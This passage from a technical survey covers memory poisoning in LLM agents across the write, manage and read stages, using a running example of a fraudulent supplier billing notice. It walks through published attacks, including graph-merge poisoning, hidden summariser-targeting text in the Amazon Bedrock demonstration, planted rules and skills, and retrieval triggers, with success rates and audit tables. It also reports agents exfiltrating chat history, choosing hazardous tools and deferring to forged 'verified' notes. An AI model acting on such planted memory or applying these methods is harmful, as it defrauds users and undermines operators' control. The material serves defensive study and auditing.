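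Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low and left open whether the product team would fix the flaw. Rehberger does not report a fix. Techzine writes that after his earlier reports, Google had restricted how Gemini displays links, which closed the known route for sending data out. Google took no further steps against indirect injection or delayed tool use.

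Other researchers have since attacked Gemini through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) presents their study, which covers 14 attack scenarios and five classes of threat, including permanent memory poisoning.

There is much less evidence of use by real attackers. Dash and colleagues list Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as systems with "real-world incidents". But the Gemini incident they cite is Rehberger's own demonstration, so the phrase includes research on live products and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. Their source for Microsoft is a February 2026 report by the company's Defender security research team on manipulating AI memory for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the same report when discussing how persistent recommendations are planted. A seller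 has an obvious commercial reason to make an assistant remember its product as the user's favourite, and doesn't need stolen passwords or a fraudulent invoice to do so.

The laboratory trials don't measure how often such attempts occur. A write success rate of 98% is the share of attempted attacks that get false content stored, so it is compatible with Google's view that few people will attack. Attempts against the invoice assistant are plausible, though, because fraudsters already send false billing details to human clerks.

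### What to list and log

In this example, the invoice assistant has a standing policy to save useful supplier details and a memory system that extracts facts. The attacker's message contains no command. The assistant opens it while summarizing the clerk's mail, judges the new contact useful and passes it to the memory system, which shortens it to one sentence. By Monday lunchtime, the store contains an entry with the supplier's name, the attacker's address and the date. The clerk has read an accurate summary of her mail and has no reason to suspect anything.

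To find out whether this could happen, an auditor first lists every path by which content can enter the store, including the model's memory tool, any separate manager, compaction, skill creation, and people or programs that can edit the files directly. For each path, the list should give the event that starts a write, the model or rule that decides what to save, the sources it can draw on, and the users whose later sessions will receive the result. It should also quote the saving policy exactly, since the contrast between OpenClaw and HERMES suggests that a loose policy can matter more than the model.

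The log then has to capture each write as it happens. In the invoice case, a useful record would look like this.

| What to log | Invoice example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event and channel | Standing policy, while summarising mail | Shows that the clerk did not ask for the write |
| Sources in the context window | Message number, sender's address, result of sender authentication | Links the entry to an outsider |
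| Text before and after rewording | The notice and the one-sentence fact | Shows where the mention of the sender disappeared |
| Memory entries already loaded | The supplier's older record | Reveals whether earlier entries influenced this one, as in MINJA |
| Model, prompts and memory software, with versions | The set-up running on Monday | Allows someone to repeat the write |
| Outcome and any notice shown | Entry stored, clerk not notified | Shows whether anyone had a chance to object |

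The log should also record declined writes, because a run of failed attempts is an early warning. Counting refusals in the chat is a poor substitute, because it would miss attacks on some models that it would catch on others. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude more often refused openly, whereas other models tended to ignore a failed attack without comment.

Finally, the log must include a copy of the passage that produced the entry, because the original message may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The company has to keep that copy for at least as long as it keeps the entry.

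## The manage stage and how merging, summarising and forgetting are exploited

The invoice assistant's store now holds two records of the packaging supplier: Monday's false billing contact and an older entry with the real one, which the clerk has relied on for two years. The software processes them together in the manage stage, when it changes existing entries. Much of this work can run in the background, and it can affect entries not mentioned in the attacker's message.

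### Adding, updating, deleting or keeping a fact

In Mem0's 2025 design, where an LLM picks one of four operations for each new fact, every choice can help an attacker.

| Decision | Effect on the supplier's record | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Both contacts stay in the store | The false contact competes with the true one in every later search |
| Update | The false address replaces the true one | Later searches return only the false address |
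| Delete | The system removes the true contact because the new one contradicts it | The company loses correct information, even if someone later removes the false entry |
| Do nothing | The record stays as it is | Nothing at first, but if the false contact is already in the store, the system may ignore the supplier's genuine correction |

An update is probably the most useful outcome for the attacker, because it leaves no visible conflict. Mem0's newer algorithm only adds facts, so it doesn't allow updates.

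Models also make bad memory updates when nobody is attacking. In an example from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a very small open model, Qwen-3 0.6B, overwrote a stored fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. The 8B version, which has about 13 times as many parameters, kept the car fact.

To see why, the researchers found the internal features that most influenced the model's output at each stage. They switched off the top ten and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred output changed, compared with switching off ten random features from the same layers. For the 0.6B model, the smallest, the difference was 0.259 at the manage stage. At the write and read stages it was 0.004 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. In the 4B model, all three differences were large. The 0.6B model could therefore choose between "update" and "do nothing"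 even though the test detected no features for handling the facts themselves. Google's Gemma-3 models showed the same pattern.

The method does not trace attention, the part of a model that moves information between words, so it may have missed some of that machinery. The pattern also holds only for Mem0's prompts. With A-MEM's more structured prompts, the write stage was already detectable at 0.6B. Still, the result suggests that giving memory management to a small model to save money is risky, because a wrong "update" is still a valid reply and produces no error message.

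In the same study, the 8B model failed 193 of 500 questions about long chat histories. The researchers attributed 76 failures to writing, 38 (about a fifth) to managing and 79 to reading. An LLM judge helped assign these labels, and it agreed with people only 79% to 84% of the time. A diagnostic based on the model's internal features identified the responsible stage in 76.2% of cases, and an LLM that read the full log did so in 73.1%. An auditor with good logs therefore loses little accuracy by not having access to the model's internals.

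### Rewriting linked notes

In A-MEM, adding a note can lead the LLM to rewrite the existing notes most similar to it. For the false billing notice, these would probably include notes on the supplier's contract, its past invoices and an old dispute. If the LLM updates their descriptions to mention the new contact, several genuine notes will then support the false one.

The attack also changes neighbouring notes, and deleting the original notice does not restore them. Their new keywords may change which questions retrieve them. Each note's original content remains, however, so an auditor can compare it with the rewritten description. This risk follows from A-MEM's design, and the rates in the previous section do not measure it.

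### Merging a false relation into a graph

When a graph memory adds a triplet of entity, relation and value, it matches the entity and the relation to existing ones only approximately. If another company's name is nearly identical to the supplier's, the memory could therefore attach that company's details to the supplier's node.

Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, built an attack on this merging step. Suppose the graph contains the true relation

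$$\pi^+ = (\text{packaging supplier},\ \text{billing contact},\ \text{genuine address}).$$

The attacker wants the system to add

$$\pi^- = (\text{packaging supplier},\ \text{invoice contact},\ \text{attacker's address}).$$

The false relation must refer to the same entity as the true one but give a different value. The relation names can differ, as long as the system treats them as equivalent or retrieves them together. Once the false relation is attached to the supplier's node, a question about the supplier's billing can return both addresses, and the model has to choose between them.

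An ordinary false statement often fails to get this far. The system may not extract a relation from it, may attach the relation to the wrong entity, or may give it a type that doesn't compete with the true relation. ShadowMerge therefore selects an entity that later questions are likely to mention, constructs a relation that conflicts with the true one, and then words the result as a normal remark.

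Luo and colleagues tested the attack on agents that used Mem0's graph memory, with GPT-5.5 both extracting relations and answering questions. The attacker, an ordinary user of a shared store, sent a single message. In each of 113 experiments, the store first received 20 background interactions and one genuine interaction about the target entity. After the attack, the researchers asked five related questions and ten unrelated ones. The table gives the share of related questions that produced the attacker's answer. GRAGPoison is an earlier attack on collections of documents indexed as graphs.

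| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping | Office tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| MINJA, adapted | 15.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 29.3% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

The agents answered 97.3% of unrelated questions correctly after the attack, compared with 98.4% without it. A general quality check would probably miss a change that small.

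On average, the system merged the false relation in 95.8% of cases and gave the attacker's answer in 93.8%, so almost every successful merge led to a wrong answer. When a search returned the false relation, it ranked first 91.6% of the time.

Rewording messages before storage did not make the attack less successful. On a smaller sample, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time with and without rewording, because a paraphrase normally keeps the entity, the relation and the value. In a check on ten office tasks with Graphiti, another graph memory, the attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the failures came from merging and retrieval.

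The tests favoured the attacker in some respects, because only one genuine interaction supported the true relation and the agents could not fall back on ordinary text memory. The attacker has to guess which entity future questions will mention, but this is easy when the target is a known supplier.

The false billing notice already names a supplier, a relation and a value, so it may merge more easily than the plain claims in the table. But it would arrive by email, whereas the tested messages came from a user's chat. The outcome also depends on how the graph handles conflicts. If an LLM marks the older relation as invalid, as Mem0's original graph design allows, the false contact no longer has to compete with the true one.

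### Compaction poisoning

In compaction poisoning, an attacker supplies text meant to influence which details an agent keeps when it summarises a long history. The details left out may not be stored anywhere else.

An attacker can exploit summarising by repeating a claim. People often repeat what matters to them, so a summariser tends to treat a recurring point as important. If a message, its attachment and a follow-up all give the new billing contact, the contact looks like a main topic of the week. HERMES stored most of MPBench's repeated claims.

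Outside text also counts towards the length that triggers compaction. With HERMES's 2,200-character limit, a 1,500-character email from an attacker uses about two-thirds of the space, so compaction happens sooner and the attacker has written most of the text being summarised.

Each round of summarising also drops details that occur rarely, which Du calls summarisation drift. In his example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day and summarises its history at least three times in a week. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but tends to vanish by the third. Du doesn't measure this, though he says it mirrors reported problems with deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

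A clerk may have told the assistant once, months ago, to phone a supplier before accepting new bank details. Because she never repeated the instruction, a summariser may well drop it. An attacker who triggers extra rounds of summarising could make that happen sooner.

### The Amazon Bedrock demonstration

*When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, demonstrates a poisoned summary on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial service for building agents. At the end of each session, Bedrock uses an LLM to summarise the user's goals and the agent's actions. It inserts this summary into the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

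The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's Nova Premier model and default prompts, and gave each user a separate memory. In the demonstration, the attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page about national parks. The page contains hidden text that targets the summariser and is unrelated to the user's question, so the assistant answers the question normally.

When the session ends, the summarising prompt includes the whole page as the result of a tool call. The hidden text imitates the markers that enclose the conversation in that prompt, so some of it looks like part of the developer's instructions. An invented exchange then repeats the attacker's instructions to make the summariser more likely to keep them. In later sessions, the assistant follows them and sends the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

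The attacker gains authority as well as persistence, because text from a web page ends up among the system instructions, the part of the input that a model is supposed to trust most.

Unit 42 presents this as a proof of concept and attributes it to the general problem of prompt injection, not to a flaw in Bedrock. The researchers left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off. Amazon told them that such attacks are easy to mitigate by enabling the filter's prompt-attack policy, but the demonstration did not test this.

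### Distilling cases into a general rule

Agents can also turn repeated experiences into rules. In another of Du's examples, a customer service agent processes hundreds of returns and learns that customers who received damaged items within seven days can get an express replacement. Such a rule saves work, but it is also a good target for attackers because it affects cases they never mentioned.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, a different team from the one behind MemPoison, induced agents to write harmful rules from records that look correct. Each record has a task, a solution and a severe consequence that supposedly follows from handling the task differently. The solution uses a method $m$ that works in this unusual case but rarely elsewhere. If $S(t,m)$ is 1 when the method solves task $t$ and 0 when it fails, the attacker wants

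$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}[S(t,m)] < \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the range of ordinary tasks and $\epsilon$ is a small number.

In one example, a user asks for a flight to a beach resort. The agent books it without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. A second record describes a ski trip and a blizzard. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before any travel booking. That lesson is reasonable for those two trips, but the agent later applies it to an indoor business meeting. The example fits the definition only loosely, because the recorded solution is a routine one followed by a disaster rather than the unusual method the definition describes.

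The researchers submitted ten such cases through normal conversation, let the agent reflect on them, and then gave it ordinary tasks. The results below are for GPT-4o, and the accuracy figures come from an agent with LangChain's memory.

| Task | Agent formed the intended rule | Rule affected later tasks | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77.43% | 59.14% | 92.86% | 38.57% |
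| Medical exam questions | 68.29% | 52.00% | 85.71% | 44.86% |
| Tool use | 85.09% | 71.93% | 99.12% | 87.72% |

In the tool tasks, the attack aimed to waste resources, which makes it an attack on availability. It raised the average number of steps per task from 1.16 to 2.83.

Most of the attack's effect came from the threatened consequence. Without it, the same tasks and solutions affected only 14.57% of later mathematics problems. Distillation made the harm worse, but the attack still affected 47.14% of mathematics problems and 34.29% of medical questions when the agent kept the cases without summarising them into a rule.

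The attack was weak when the planted cases made up a small share of the batch the agent reflected on, and strongest when they filled it. An assistant that reflects on a full week's mail would mix a few planted cases with many genuine ones, so the table probably overstates the risk in that case. An agent that reflects after every few interactions is more exposed.

These records contain little that a content check could flag. With an LLM auditor looking for harmful or false material, OEP still affected 40.29% of mathematics problems, compared with less than 15% for four earlier attacks. Requiring the agent to look for a wider range of cases before storing a rule reduced the rate from 59.14% to 37.43%, and having several agents debate the rule first reduced it to 28.86%.

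In the invoice case, a temporary worker could tell the assistant about two suppliers that really had changed their contacts. In both cases, a message to the old address went unanswered and a delivery stopped. If the assistant concludes that it should always use the contact in the latest message, it will follow the attacker's notice without further manipulation.

### Making and refining skills

An agent that saves a bad lesson as a skill can end up following it as a routine. On HERMES, more than half of MPBench's attempts to insert a harmful step into a new skill succeeded. If the agent then refines the skill after each use, it may treat the harmful step as an established part of a working procedure.

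Wang and colleagues tested OEP on a version of OpenClaw with an added self-improving skill, which summarised each task, stored the lesson and retrieved it for later work. Even with GPT-5.4, a strong model, the attack cut accuracy from 98.86% to 28.57% on mathematics and from 93.14% to 69.43% on medical questions. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers suggest that more capable models follow and generalise the planted lesson more readily.

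Lin and colleagues describe an attack called Zombie Agents, in which later memory updates renew the injected content. They also cite a study in which deleting harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance because the agent had already built other skills from them.

### Decay, eviction and attacks on availability

A store that never forgets fills up with outdated entries, so many systems let them expire. MemoryBank, a research system, uses a curve modelled on human forgetting:

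$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is the retention of an entry, $t$ is the time since the agent last recalled it, and $S$ is its strength. Each recall raises $S$, so entries the agent recalls regularly fade more slowly.

For illustration, suppose $S$ starts at 10 days, each recall adds 10 days to $S$ and resets $t$ to zero, and the system deletes any entry whose retention falls below 0.10. The false billing contact and the clerk's rule to phone suppliers before accepting new bank details enter the store on the same day. The assistant recalls the contact on days 7, 14 and 21, but no task leads it to recall the rule. The table shows each entry's retention on the listed days, just before any recall.

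| Day | False contact, recalled weekly | Phone rule, never recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 28 | 0.84 | 0.06, already deleted |

The rule crosses the threshold after about 23 days. By then, the strength of the false contact has risen to 40 days, so it would last 92 days after its latest recall even if nobody used it again. An attacker could encourage these recalls by sending harmless follow-up messages about the supplier, since each one gives the assistant a reason to search its memory.

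Flooding is a cruder method. If a store has a size limit and evicts the oldest or least-used entries, an attacker can push out true entries by adding many plausible new ones. A limit on loading can have a similar effect without deleting anything. Claude Code automatically loads only the beginning of its memory index, so junk near the top could push a useful line past the cutoff.

Lin and colleagues warn that retention based on recency or frequency may keep adversarial entries while discarding legitimate ones. They reason from how such policies work and give no measured success rate for flooding or eviction. Builders should test for this risk, but they can't rank it against ShadowMerge or OEP using current figures.

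### Content that shifts without an attacker

Some changes in the store happen without an attack. For example, a stored note can express more certainty than the person who supplied it did. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) presents PASB, a benchmark for persistent sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with a user's claim even when it is wrong. In the first chat, a user makes a claim over five turns, for example all at once or in fragments mixed with small talk. A later chat tests whether the agent still goes along with it.

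An agent might agree with the claim without having saved anything, so the benchmark also runs each task with the claim confined to the first chat. It measures persistent sycophancy as the increase in failure rate when memory carries the claim over. The benchmark has 1,600 tasks for each combination of model and agent framework.

Lin and colleagues report that some notes in these tests stated the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less, which suggests that the stored wording was part of the cause.

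Repeated consolidation can also make useful memories worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles, all of which it solved without memory. The model then repeatedly updated a memory built from the puzzles and their correct solutions, and its accuracy collapsed as the updates continued. Changing the order and grouping of the same records also produced qualitatively different memories.

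Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, isolated the effect of order. They describe the memory that a system forms as

$$M = F(\Phi(S, \tau)),$$

where $S$ is the set of experiences the system retains, $\tau$ is their order, $\Phi$ turns them into the history that the system learns from, and $F$ is the process that forms the memory. The benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. Depending on the case, the poisoned version changes the stored content, the supporting evidence, the context in which a lesson applies, the choice of experiences to retain, or only their order.

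All six models tested were vulnerable to all five kinds of change. Changing only the order of a fixed set of genuine experiences could alter later behaviour, although this depended on the updating procedure. The benchmark counts only questions that the model answered as intended both without memory and with clean memory. Its attack rates therefore measure how often poisoned memory spoils a correct answer, not how often such attacks occur.

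An attacker can exploit the order in which memories are consolidated only if outside events can influence it. If a system consolidates memories every Friday evening in order of arrival, anyone who can send an email on Friday afternoon has some control over which memory is processed last.

### What to compare before and after consolidation

An auditor needs copies of the store from before and after each consolidation run. The comparison should cover the whole store, because errors like the overwritten car fact can affect entries unrelated to the current session. In the invoice case, the comparison might show these differences.

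| Before | After | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Billing contact: genuine address | Billing contact: attacker's address | Which source replaced the old value, and did it have the authority to do so? |
| "An email states that the contact has changed" | "The contact has changed" | Has the entry lost its source or become more certain? |
| "For this order, the clerk accepted a new contact after a phone call" | "Accept new contacts when suppliers send them" | Did a condition disappear when one case became a rule? |
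| "Phone suppliers before accepting new bank details" | No entry | Did a person delete it, or did it expire or drop out of a summary? |
| "The carrier collects on Fridays" | "The carrier collects on request" | Why did an entry about another company change? |

For graph memories, the auditor should also list every entity with two different values for equivalent relations. For systems with decay, the copies should include each entry's strength and when it was last recalled, so that the auditor can spot a true entry that is close to deletion before the system deletes it.

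The differences show what changed but not always why. To find the cause, the auditor can restore the earlier copy in a test environment and run consolidation again without the suspicious message. If the genuine contact then survives, the message probably caused the change. Running the original inputs in a different order shows whether their order affects the result. Each version needs several runs, because an LLM can make a different choice from the same input.

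These reruns require the raw records, which Du recommends keeping in full alongside any summaries. Without those records, the auditor can only compare one summary with another.

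## The read stage and how stored falsehoods are retrieved and acted on

When the clerk asks about the mismatched invoice three weeks later, the stored false billing contact does harm only if the assistant finds it and relies on it. If the manage stage kept both the false contact and the genuine one, the read stage determines which of them the assistant uses.

### Five steps from a request to an action

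A planted entry has to get through every step of reading.

| Step | What happens | Invoice example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming the query | The software or the model turns the task into search text | "Packaging supplier, billing contact" | A query that touches the planted entry's subject |
| Scoring | The software gives each entry a number | Both contacts receive a score | A high score |
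| Selecting | The software keeps the highest-scoring entries | It keeps the top one, or the top five | A score above the cutoff |
| Placing | The software inserts the selected entries into the model's input | The contact appears under a heading for known facts | A place and a label that the model takes seriously |
| Using | The model plans and calls tools | The assistant writes to the attacker's address | A model that prefers the entry to other evidence |

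Agents differ in when and how they form the query. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the agent searches its memory once before each session, using the user's request. Other agents search again before every step, or let the model write the search text. An outsider can't see the query and has to guess its wording. For the billing contact, the wording is easy to guess, because any search for the supplier's details will probably contain the supplier's name.

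### Ranking two billing contacts

A common way to score entries goes back to *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues about simulated characters in a small virtual town. Each character had a long list of observations in memory, and the software ranked them by adding three terms:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays exponentially with the time since the agent last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that an LLM assigns when the agent stores the entry. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the entry. Park and colleagues rescaled each term to between 0 and 1 and weighted all three equally.

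Suppose recency is $0.99^d$, where $d$ is the number of days since the agent last retrieved the entry, or since it stored the entry if it has never retrieved it. Suppose also that the importance rating is divided by ten and the similarity is left unchanged. The two contacts might then score as follows.

| | Genuine contact | False contact |
|---|---|---|
| Days since last retrieval or storage | 40 | 21 |
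| Recency | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Importance | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Score | 1.97 | 2.19 |

The genuine contact matches the question slightly better, but the false one ranks higher because it is newer and because the LLM rated a change of details as more important than an address in routine use. The attacker can influence the recency and importance scores by choosing when to send the notice and how urgent to make it sound.

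If the assistant had retrieved only the genuine contact the day before, that entry would have a recency of 0.99 and a score of 2.29, enough to outrank the false one. But a search for the supplier would probably return both entries and reset both dates. Their recency would then be equal, and the false contact would rank higher because it scores 1.38 on the other two terms, against 1.30 for the genuine one.

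The ranking matters more when the software selects fewer entries. If it keeps only the top one, the model never receives the genuine address, but if it keeps five, the model probably receives both addresses and may detect the conflict. A larger selection isn't a defence by itself, because it also lets in planted entries that don't rank first.

### Memory that always loads and memory the agent has to search

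Some systems, such as HERMES, always load their stored memory, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. Always loading the memory helps the clerk because her rule about phoning suppliers before accepting new bank details will be in the model's context even if her request doesn't resemble it. With a search tool, the model has to decide to search, and a query about a mismatched invoice may not return a rule about phone calls.

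Memory that always loads takes up space in every request, so it has to stay small, and frequent compaction can lose details. A store that the agent searches can hold years of supplier records while taking up little space in each request.

The two designs also expose the agent differently. In the earlier expression $w \cdot r \cdot a$, always loading an entry sets the retrieval probability $r$ to 1 for as long as the entry survives. A false billing contact in the system prompt is present even when the clerk asks for help with a holiday rota, but has little effect there. A planted instruction that applies to every task is much more dangerous, because it reaches the model without a search having to retrieve it. In MPBench, HERMES later followed a far larger share of its successfully planted payloads than OpenClaw did, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

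Searching limits this exposure only if planted entries don't match unrelated requests. Most of the planted entries in Pulipaka and colleagues' trial didn't, but the entries weren't written to match every topic. An attacker can try to write one that does.

Many systems combine both designs. MemoryOS, a research system with three tiers, inserts all of the most recent exchanges into the model's input. Older exchanges move to a second tier, where the software groups them by topic and searches them, and a third tier holds profiles of the user and the assistant. A new payload therefore reaches the model without a search, and needs to be retrieved by one only after it leaves the first tier. Testers who ask the follow-up question immediately after planting the entry would measure the case that is easier for the attacker.

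### Attacks on selection

In *AgentPoison*, an early attack on this step, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) looked for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a part of the embedding space far from ordinary requests. The attacker's entries contain the same phrase and lie in the same region, so a request with the phrase retrieves them. Other requests retrieve normal entries, and the agent seems to work as usual.

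The researchers tested driving, question-answering and health-record agents. They report that the agents retrieved the malicious entries in 82% of cases and carried out the attack end to end in 63%, while normal performance fell by less than 1%. If every success required retrieval, about 77% of retrievals led to the harmful action. The abstract's figure of more than 80% "attack success" is closer to the retrieval rate than to the end-to-end rate.

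These results assume an attacker with a lot of access, who can already add entries to the store and knows the encoder that computes the embeddings, though the trigger phrase also worked on other encoders. The phrase must also appear in the user's request, and the invoice attacker has no way to make the clerk type an odd phrase. The rates also exclude the write stage, which in later tests often broke the link between phrase and payload.

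InjecMEM drops the write access and the trigger. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, let the attacker interact with the agent only once, after which the agent logs the exchange as usual. The attacker's message has one part that covers a topic broadly, so that later questions on the topic retrieve it, and another that steers the model towards a fixed output. They mainly attacked MemoryOS, which scores the match between an exchange $p$ and a topic group $g$ as

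$$\text{sim}(p,g) = \lambda \cos\big(E(p), E(\sigma(g))\big) + (1-\lambda)\, f(p,\sigma(g)).$$

Here $E$ computes embeddings, $\sigma(g)$ is the group's summary, $f$ measures overlap between LLM-extracted keywords, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between embeddings and keywords. Keywords help the system organise long histories, but they also give an attacker a second way to match a topic.

The success rates mentioned earlier, 76.6% given retrieval and 35.6% for retrieval and success together, come from MemoryOS. Dividing the second by the first gives the retrieval rate:

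$$\frac{0.356}{0.766} \approx 0.465.$$

This agrees with the 46.5% that Tian and colleagues report separately. Retrieval was therefore the harder step on MemoryOS. On MemGPT, the attack had a retrieval rate of 37.2% and succeeded in 48.6% of the cases where retrieval occurred, for a joint rate of 18.1%. An auditor who sees only the success rate given retrieval would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than two in both systems.

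Retrieval rates also fell over time. For questions about finance, MemoryOS returned the poisoned exchange 52.4% of the time on the first question after the attack, but 30.2% of the time over the first 50. It returned an ordinary paragraph about finance about as often at first (51.6%), but only 5.6% of the time over 50 questions. The false billing notice resembles an ordinary paragraph, but it concerns one supplier. Far fewer entries are about that supplier than about finance as a whole, so the notice may continue to be retrieved for longer than the 5.6% suggests.

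The attacker must know which model the agent uses, because they tune the steering part on a copy of it. When tuned on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the steering part failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion models but still worked on a fine-tuned copy of the 7-billion one. When tuned on two sizes together, it succeeded 64.2% of the time after retrieval on the 14-billion model, which was not used for tuning. Three older injection methods never produced the attacker's output in the same tests. MemoryOS keeps the original text of each exchange, and the researchers leave systems that heavily rewrite it to future work.

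### Why retrieved text carries authority

The supplier's notice reached the assistant as an email from a stranger. When it is retrieved from memory, the model may see only a sentence, without the sender, under a heading such as "Known facts about this supplier". The heading makes the claim look as if someone has already accepted it. Some system prompts also tell the model to put stored preferences ahead of its default guidelines.

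An agent may also treat a record of past work as an example to copy. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) exploits this by planting false records of success. Each record describes a risky shortcut for a common task and carries a label such as "validated" or "safe". For the invoice assistant, a planted record might describe how the assistant once accepted a supplier's new bank details without phoning to check them, and the payment went through.

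One test used a data-analysis agent built on the MetaGPT framework, with GPT-4o as the model. The store held 100 harmless records and 10 malicious ones. For each request, the agent ran two searches, one by shared words and one by embedding, and kept up to three results from each, so a malicious record needed to rank highly in only one. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23, or 47.9%, were malicious. That is about five times their 9.1% share of the store.

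This figure is the share of retrieved records that were malicious, not a retrieval success rate as defined here, and Srivastava and He don't report how often the agent followed a malicious record. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because the agent ran code that it found in a document, and this code created the store, including the harmless records that competed with the malicious ones. Running untrusted code is a more urgent security problem than a poisoned memory. The experiment is good evidence that a few records written to resemble common tasks can crowd the search results, but weak evidence about what the agent does after retrieving them.

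*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour. The attack forges the agent's reasoning traces, which are its notes on what it has checked and decided. The forged notes state that an earlier part of the system has already done a check, rather than telling the agent to skip it. Further forged notes cite a growing number of earlier cases, which makes the practice look established and gives the search more copies to find. In the invoice case, a forged note might state that staff had already confirmed the new contact by phone.

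The attacker in this study can write to the store directly and can mark each note as verified work by the agent. Each trial ran the same task twice, once with an empty memory and once with the forged notes, and counted as a success only if the agent acted safely in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. Across 50 trials per setting, the attack succeeded in 100% of trials on a health-records agent with each of three models. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 52% on a question-answering agent and 48% on a shopping agent. A keyword filter didn't change any of these rates, because the notes contain no suspicious commands.

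Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence the model could see. The health-records agent had to choose whether to import data with or without validation, and nothing in its input contradicted the forged notes. The question-answering agent could see two relevant passages, and the shopping agent three product listings. The agents differ in other respects too, so the test doesn't prove this explanation, but builders could try showing the invoice assistant the contact printed on the genuine invoice next to the one from memory. The forged notes also seem to have had no genuine records to compete with, since the comparison run started from an empty store. They may succeed less often against an agent with a long history.

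An agent can retrieve a note without relying on it. In 100 tasks without an attack, the health-records agent retrieved reasoning traces 98% of the time and used them 63.3% of the time. An auditor therefore needs to record both retrieval and use.

### Steering the choice of tool

A planted memory can affect which tool an agent runs, as well as what it retrieves, answers or skips. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between a safe tool and a hazardous but legitimate one. When a server was faulty, for example, the agent could inspect the logs or shut the machine down at once.

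The researchers added three records to a store of 300 harmless ones. One contained a statistic, another an account of a past incident and the third a recommended practice. All three favoured the hazardous tool, but none contained an order to use it. The tests covered ten models and three benchmarks, with three scenarios per benchmark and 200 tasks per scenario. Agents retrieved at least one planted record in 90.5% to 93.8% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. They chose the hazardous tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks, depending on the benchmark and the model.

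The attack was stronger when different kinds of record appeared to agree. In one comparison, three records of the same kind led the agent to the hazardous tool in 59.4% of tasks, while one record of each kind did so in 78.6%. The mixed records were also retrieved more often (93.8% versus 81.5%), so persuasion explains only part of the difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that entries that agree are independent. For example, a contact that appears in a supplier fact, a past case and a rule has only one source if all three came from the same email.

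These main results assume that the attacker's records are already in the store. When the attacker delivered them through conversation and the memory software processed them first, the average success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points. Success also fell, to 43.1%, when the number of harmless records in the store grew from 300 to 2,000, so dilution helps, but slowly. The attacker also needs to know how the memory software rewrites text, which is realistic for open-source frameworks but less so for closed products. The tests covered only single decisions, and in a longer task a person or a later step might catch the mistake.

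*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the broader problem a memory control flow attack. An agent's control flow is the sequence of tools it calls, with the arguments it gives them. In this attack, an ordinary conversation leaves a standing policy in memory, such as always using one particular tool. The attack succeeds only if the agent retrieves the stored policy in a later harmless task and breaks the system's safety policy as a result.

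The experiment used 36 tools from each of two widely used collections, LangChain and LlamaHub, with a safe and a risky variant of each tool. The session history was cleared after the policy was planted, so any remaining effect had to come from long-term memory. With no planted memory, or with a harmless one, none of the agents chose the risky tool. With the malicious memory, they chose it in 97.2% to 100% of cases. Changing the order of steps, for example paying before auditing, worked less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of cases.

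Telling the agent to stop did not correct the behaviour either. In one set of trials, the researchers did this in the same session, and the agent went back to the risky tool in later tasks every time. The correction was only in the conversation, while the policy stayed in the store and the next search retrieved it again. If the clerk tells the assistant that an address is wrong, someone also has to change or remove the stored entry.

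The table shows how often the agents chose the risky tool when the researchers varied the LangChain set-up.

| Set-up | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the risky tool labelled harmful | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Neutral label on the risky tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No instruction to put stored preferences first | 94.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 100 harmless entries added to the store | 91.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
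| Software summarises the conversation before storing it | 63.9% | 61.1% | 63.9% |

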